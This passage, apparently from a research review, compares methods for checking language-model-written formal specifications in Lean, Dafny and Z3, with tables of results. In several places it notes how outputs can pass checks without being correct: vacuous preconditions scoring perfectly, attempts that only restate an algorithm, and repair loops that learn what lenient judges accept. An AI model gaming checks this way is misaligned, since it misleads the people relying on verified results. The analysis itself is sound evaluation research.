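Without its second line, the function would accept 3 for [5, 3, 7], which would reveal the fault. The correct outputs come from the verified reference program. Xie and colleagues produced wrong outputs by having a language model write flawed versions of the program, using a tool that makes small mechanical changes to code, and altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. When a postcondition accepted a wrong output, the team sent the postcondition back to the coding agent for revision.

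Post2Exe can't translate conditions that range over infinitely many values. It also doesn't handle preconditions, for which a model has to prove that the generated and reference versions imply each other. Problems that need their own judge are another gap, since an altered output isn't necessarily wrong when a problem has several right answers. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that 61 of VeriContest's 1,007 problems are of this kind and come without test suites.

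### Training on postconditions that run

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train models that write Lean specifications. Lean can't usually evaluate a mathematical statement on a test case, so *AUXSPEC* pairs each postcondition with an executable version. Lean derives this version automatically for 35.5% of the problems. For the rest, a model writes it separately, and a theorem states that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Once that theorem is proved, the executable version can be run on any number of test cases with little compute.

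A specification passes if it compiles, gives the right result on every test case and satisfies several language-model judges. The judges check, among other things, that it covers the problem's requirements and doesn't just restate an algorithm. The training reward depends on where an attempt first fails. It is 0.1 if the attempt does not compile, 0.2 if it fails a test, 0.1 if it only restates an algorithm, 0.4 if it falls short on overall quality, and 1 if it passes everything. The reward for restating an algorithm is lower than for failing a test because, at 0.3, such attempts would score above average in groups where no attempt succeeds, and training would reinforce them.

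The team first trained two Qwen models on accepted examples, then used reinforcement learning with this reward. The table shows the percentage of 300 held-out problems that each model solved with one attempt and with four.

| Model size | Before training | After imitating examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 0.2 / 0.7 | 10.1 / 24.3 | 58.6 / 82.7 |
| 27 billion | 4.5 / 14.3 | 18.7 / 40.7 | 65.7 / 84.3 |

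Claude Opus 5 solved 57.7% with one attempt, the most of the seven general-purpose models compared, and 81.3% with four. On Verina, a separate benchmark of 189 problems with human-written reference specifications, the larger trained model solved 84.5% with one attempt and Opus 5 solved 77.8%.

After reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 88.2% of the problems in eight attempts, compared with 85.7% in 256 attempts after imitation alone, so more sampling didn't make up for the lack of reinforcement learning. The team also recalculated the rewards for the attempts made during training. For the larger model, 37% of the groups of attempts at writing a specification contained no success, but the staged reward still distinguished better from worse attempts in 87.9% of those groups. This is evidence that the staged reward gives a denser training signal than pass or fail, but recalculating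 rewards can't show how good a model trained on pass or fail would have become.

Training also covered repair, and refinement beat repeated sampling at test time. On ICPC-Eval, a set of programming contest problems, the larger model solved 82.7% with 16 rounds of refinement and 61.3% with 16 fresh attempts. The comparison counts attempts rather than tokens, which favours refinement. The feedback also includes the judges' comments, and a specification needs the judges' approval to pass, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judges accept.

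Xie and colleagues found a similar gap for proofs without special training. On 200 of their problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair and 20.5% with ten fresh attempts. The much weaker GLM-4.7-Flash proved 2.5% with repair and 3.5% with fresh attempts.

Testing the executable version can miss errors in the original. *AUXSPEC* tried to prove that the two versions agreed on all 3,037 problems in its data set, and this exposed mistakes in 31 that had passed every test and judge. In 19 of them, the mistake was in the original postcondition, which the tests never run. A proof of agreement can't expose a misreading that both versions share, and expert review found nine such misreadings among the 300 test problems. Two of the researchers also read 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and judged 90 correct. All the errors they found were in the conditions on valid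 inputs.

### Perfect postcondition scores with no usable inputs

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Type-checking* how a test suite can miss specification errors. In their example, a function takes any integer $x$ and may return any larger integer $y$. They wrote specifications with known faults, tested each postcondition on six correct and six incorrect $(x, y)$ pairs, and separately checked whether the precondition accepted the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

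| Precondition | Postcondition | Right pairs accepted | Wrong pairs rejected | Inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| True | $y \ge x$ | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| True | $y = x + 1$ | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| False | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

If a precondition is never true, every program meets the specification, yet the specification still gets a perfect score on the postcondition tests. Two Spec-Harness metrics would catch this fault, because PreCorr would be 0 and PostComp counts a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition admits its input. Nair and colleagues built these cases by hand, so the table shows that the fault is possible but not how often models make it.

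Nair and colleagues did not test their scores as feedback, but their tests on real model output also show how a broken evaluator can mislead a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote specifications for the Verina problems in four set-ups, and the evaluator recorded 469 failures. In 357 of them, the evaluator itself had reported an error. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, scored zero on every test because Lean couldn't evaluate it, although it reads as correct. An agent that received that score would try to repair a specification with no known fault.

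### Translating back and comparing

Tests need correct outputs from a trusted source. Consistency checks instead compare the English description, the specification and sometimes the code with one another. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for Dafny. Its name is short for "closed-loop verifiable code generation", but the loop consists of checks between the three texts, not repeated repairs.

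Dafny first verifies the code against the specification. GPT-4 then regenerates the code, specification and English description from one another, and each result has to match the original. For example, it writes a new specification from the English alone, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the existing one. Two programs match if they give the same outputs on five test inputs, and GPT-4 judges whether two English descriptions match. A program is accepted only if it passes all six checks.

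On 60 textbook programs, Clover accepted 45 of the correct versions, or 52 when each check had ten tries. It rejected all 240 faulty versions, all of which Dafny alone would have accepted. When the only fault was a weak specification, rebuilding the specification from the English description exposed the fault in all 60 cases. Rebuilding the code from the weak specification exposed it in only 26, probably because GPT-4 often guessed the intended program anyway.

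With a filter this strict, generating fresh attempts can replace repairing failed ones. GPT-4 wrote a correct program and specification from the English description for 24 of the 60 tasks in one attempt and for 41 within twenty fresh attempts. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one.

These were short programs with precise descriptions. GPT-4 also judged the English leniently, often missing omitted details. If the English leaves something out, or GPT-4 misreads it the same way each time, the three texts can agree and still be wrong.

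*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a repair step and applies it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into a formula, describes the formula in English, and translates that description into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, much as VERIMED compares several translations of one requirement. If they differ, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first, and the loop repairs that one and redoes the later ones, up to three times.

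The table gives the number of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent. "Start again" means up to three fresh runs of the whole process.

| Rules | Model | No repair | Repair a random step | Start again | Repair the diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
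| Wildlife (76) | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

Diagnosis helped only when it was reliable. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first translation in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife diagnoses. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the counts rose to 136 for the traffic rules and 72 for the wildlife rules, the highest on each set. In two repeat runs, Claude's diagnoses no longer beat starting again on the wildlife rules.

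Agreement can rise without any more formulas being correct, because the second formula is translated from a description of the first, not from the original rule. If the description and the second translation are accurate, the formulas agree even if the first one is wrong, for example because it omits a condition. When the formulas disagree, there must therefore be an error in the description or the second translation, and repairing it leaves the first formula unchanged. Claude placed 76% of its traffic diagnoses in those two steps, so much of the improvement from 67 to 128 probably did not change the formula that a user would keep.

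A small human check fits this. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing the solver's verdict, and judged as faithful 13 of the 14 that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed.

*FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to translate competition mathematics problems into Lean. If the Lean statement compiles, the same model translates it back into English and judges whether it still poses the same problem as the original text, so the check can detect a mistake in the first translation. If the statement fails to compile or fails this comparison, the model makes a second attempt with Lean's error message or the explanation of the mismatch in its prompt.

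Their experiment on 57 problems has the control that many studies of feedback lack, because the version without feedback also got a second attempt.

| Problems that passed | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's check, first attempt | 51 | 52 |
| Lean's check, second attempt | 4 | 3 |
| Consistency check, first attempt | 44 | 46 |
| Consistency check, second attempt | 8 | 0 |
| Both checks in the end | 52 (91%) | 46 (81%) |

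Compiler messages made almost no difference, but only five or six statements failed to compile at first, which left little room for improvement. The judge's explanations seem to have mattered more. Among problems without an accepted translation after the first attempt, 8 of 13 gained one with feedback and none of 11 did without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the same judge wrote the feedback and decided what passed, and it was lenient. In a comparison with correct labels, only 69.8% of the translations it accepted were right, so some of the eight recovered problems may be wrong. One geometry problem passed both checks although its Lean version omitted the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, and the team left geometry out of its data set. Taking more samples helped more than feedback did. Using five samples per problem instead of one raised the final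 pass rate from 60% to 91%, though each extra sample gives a lenient judge another chance to accept a wrong translation.
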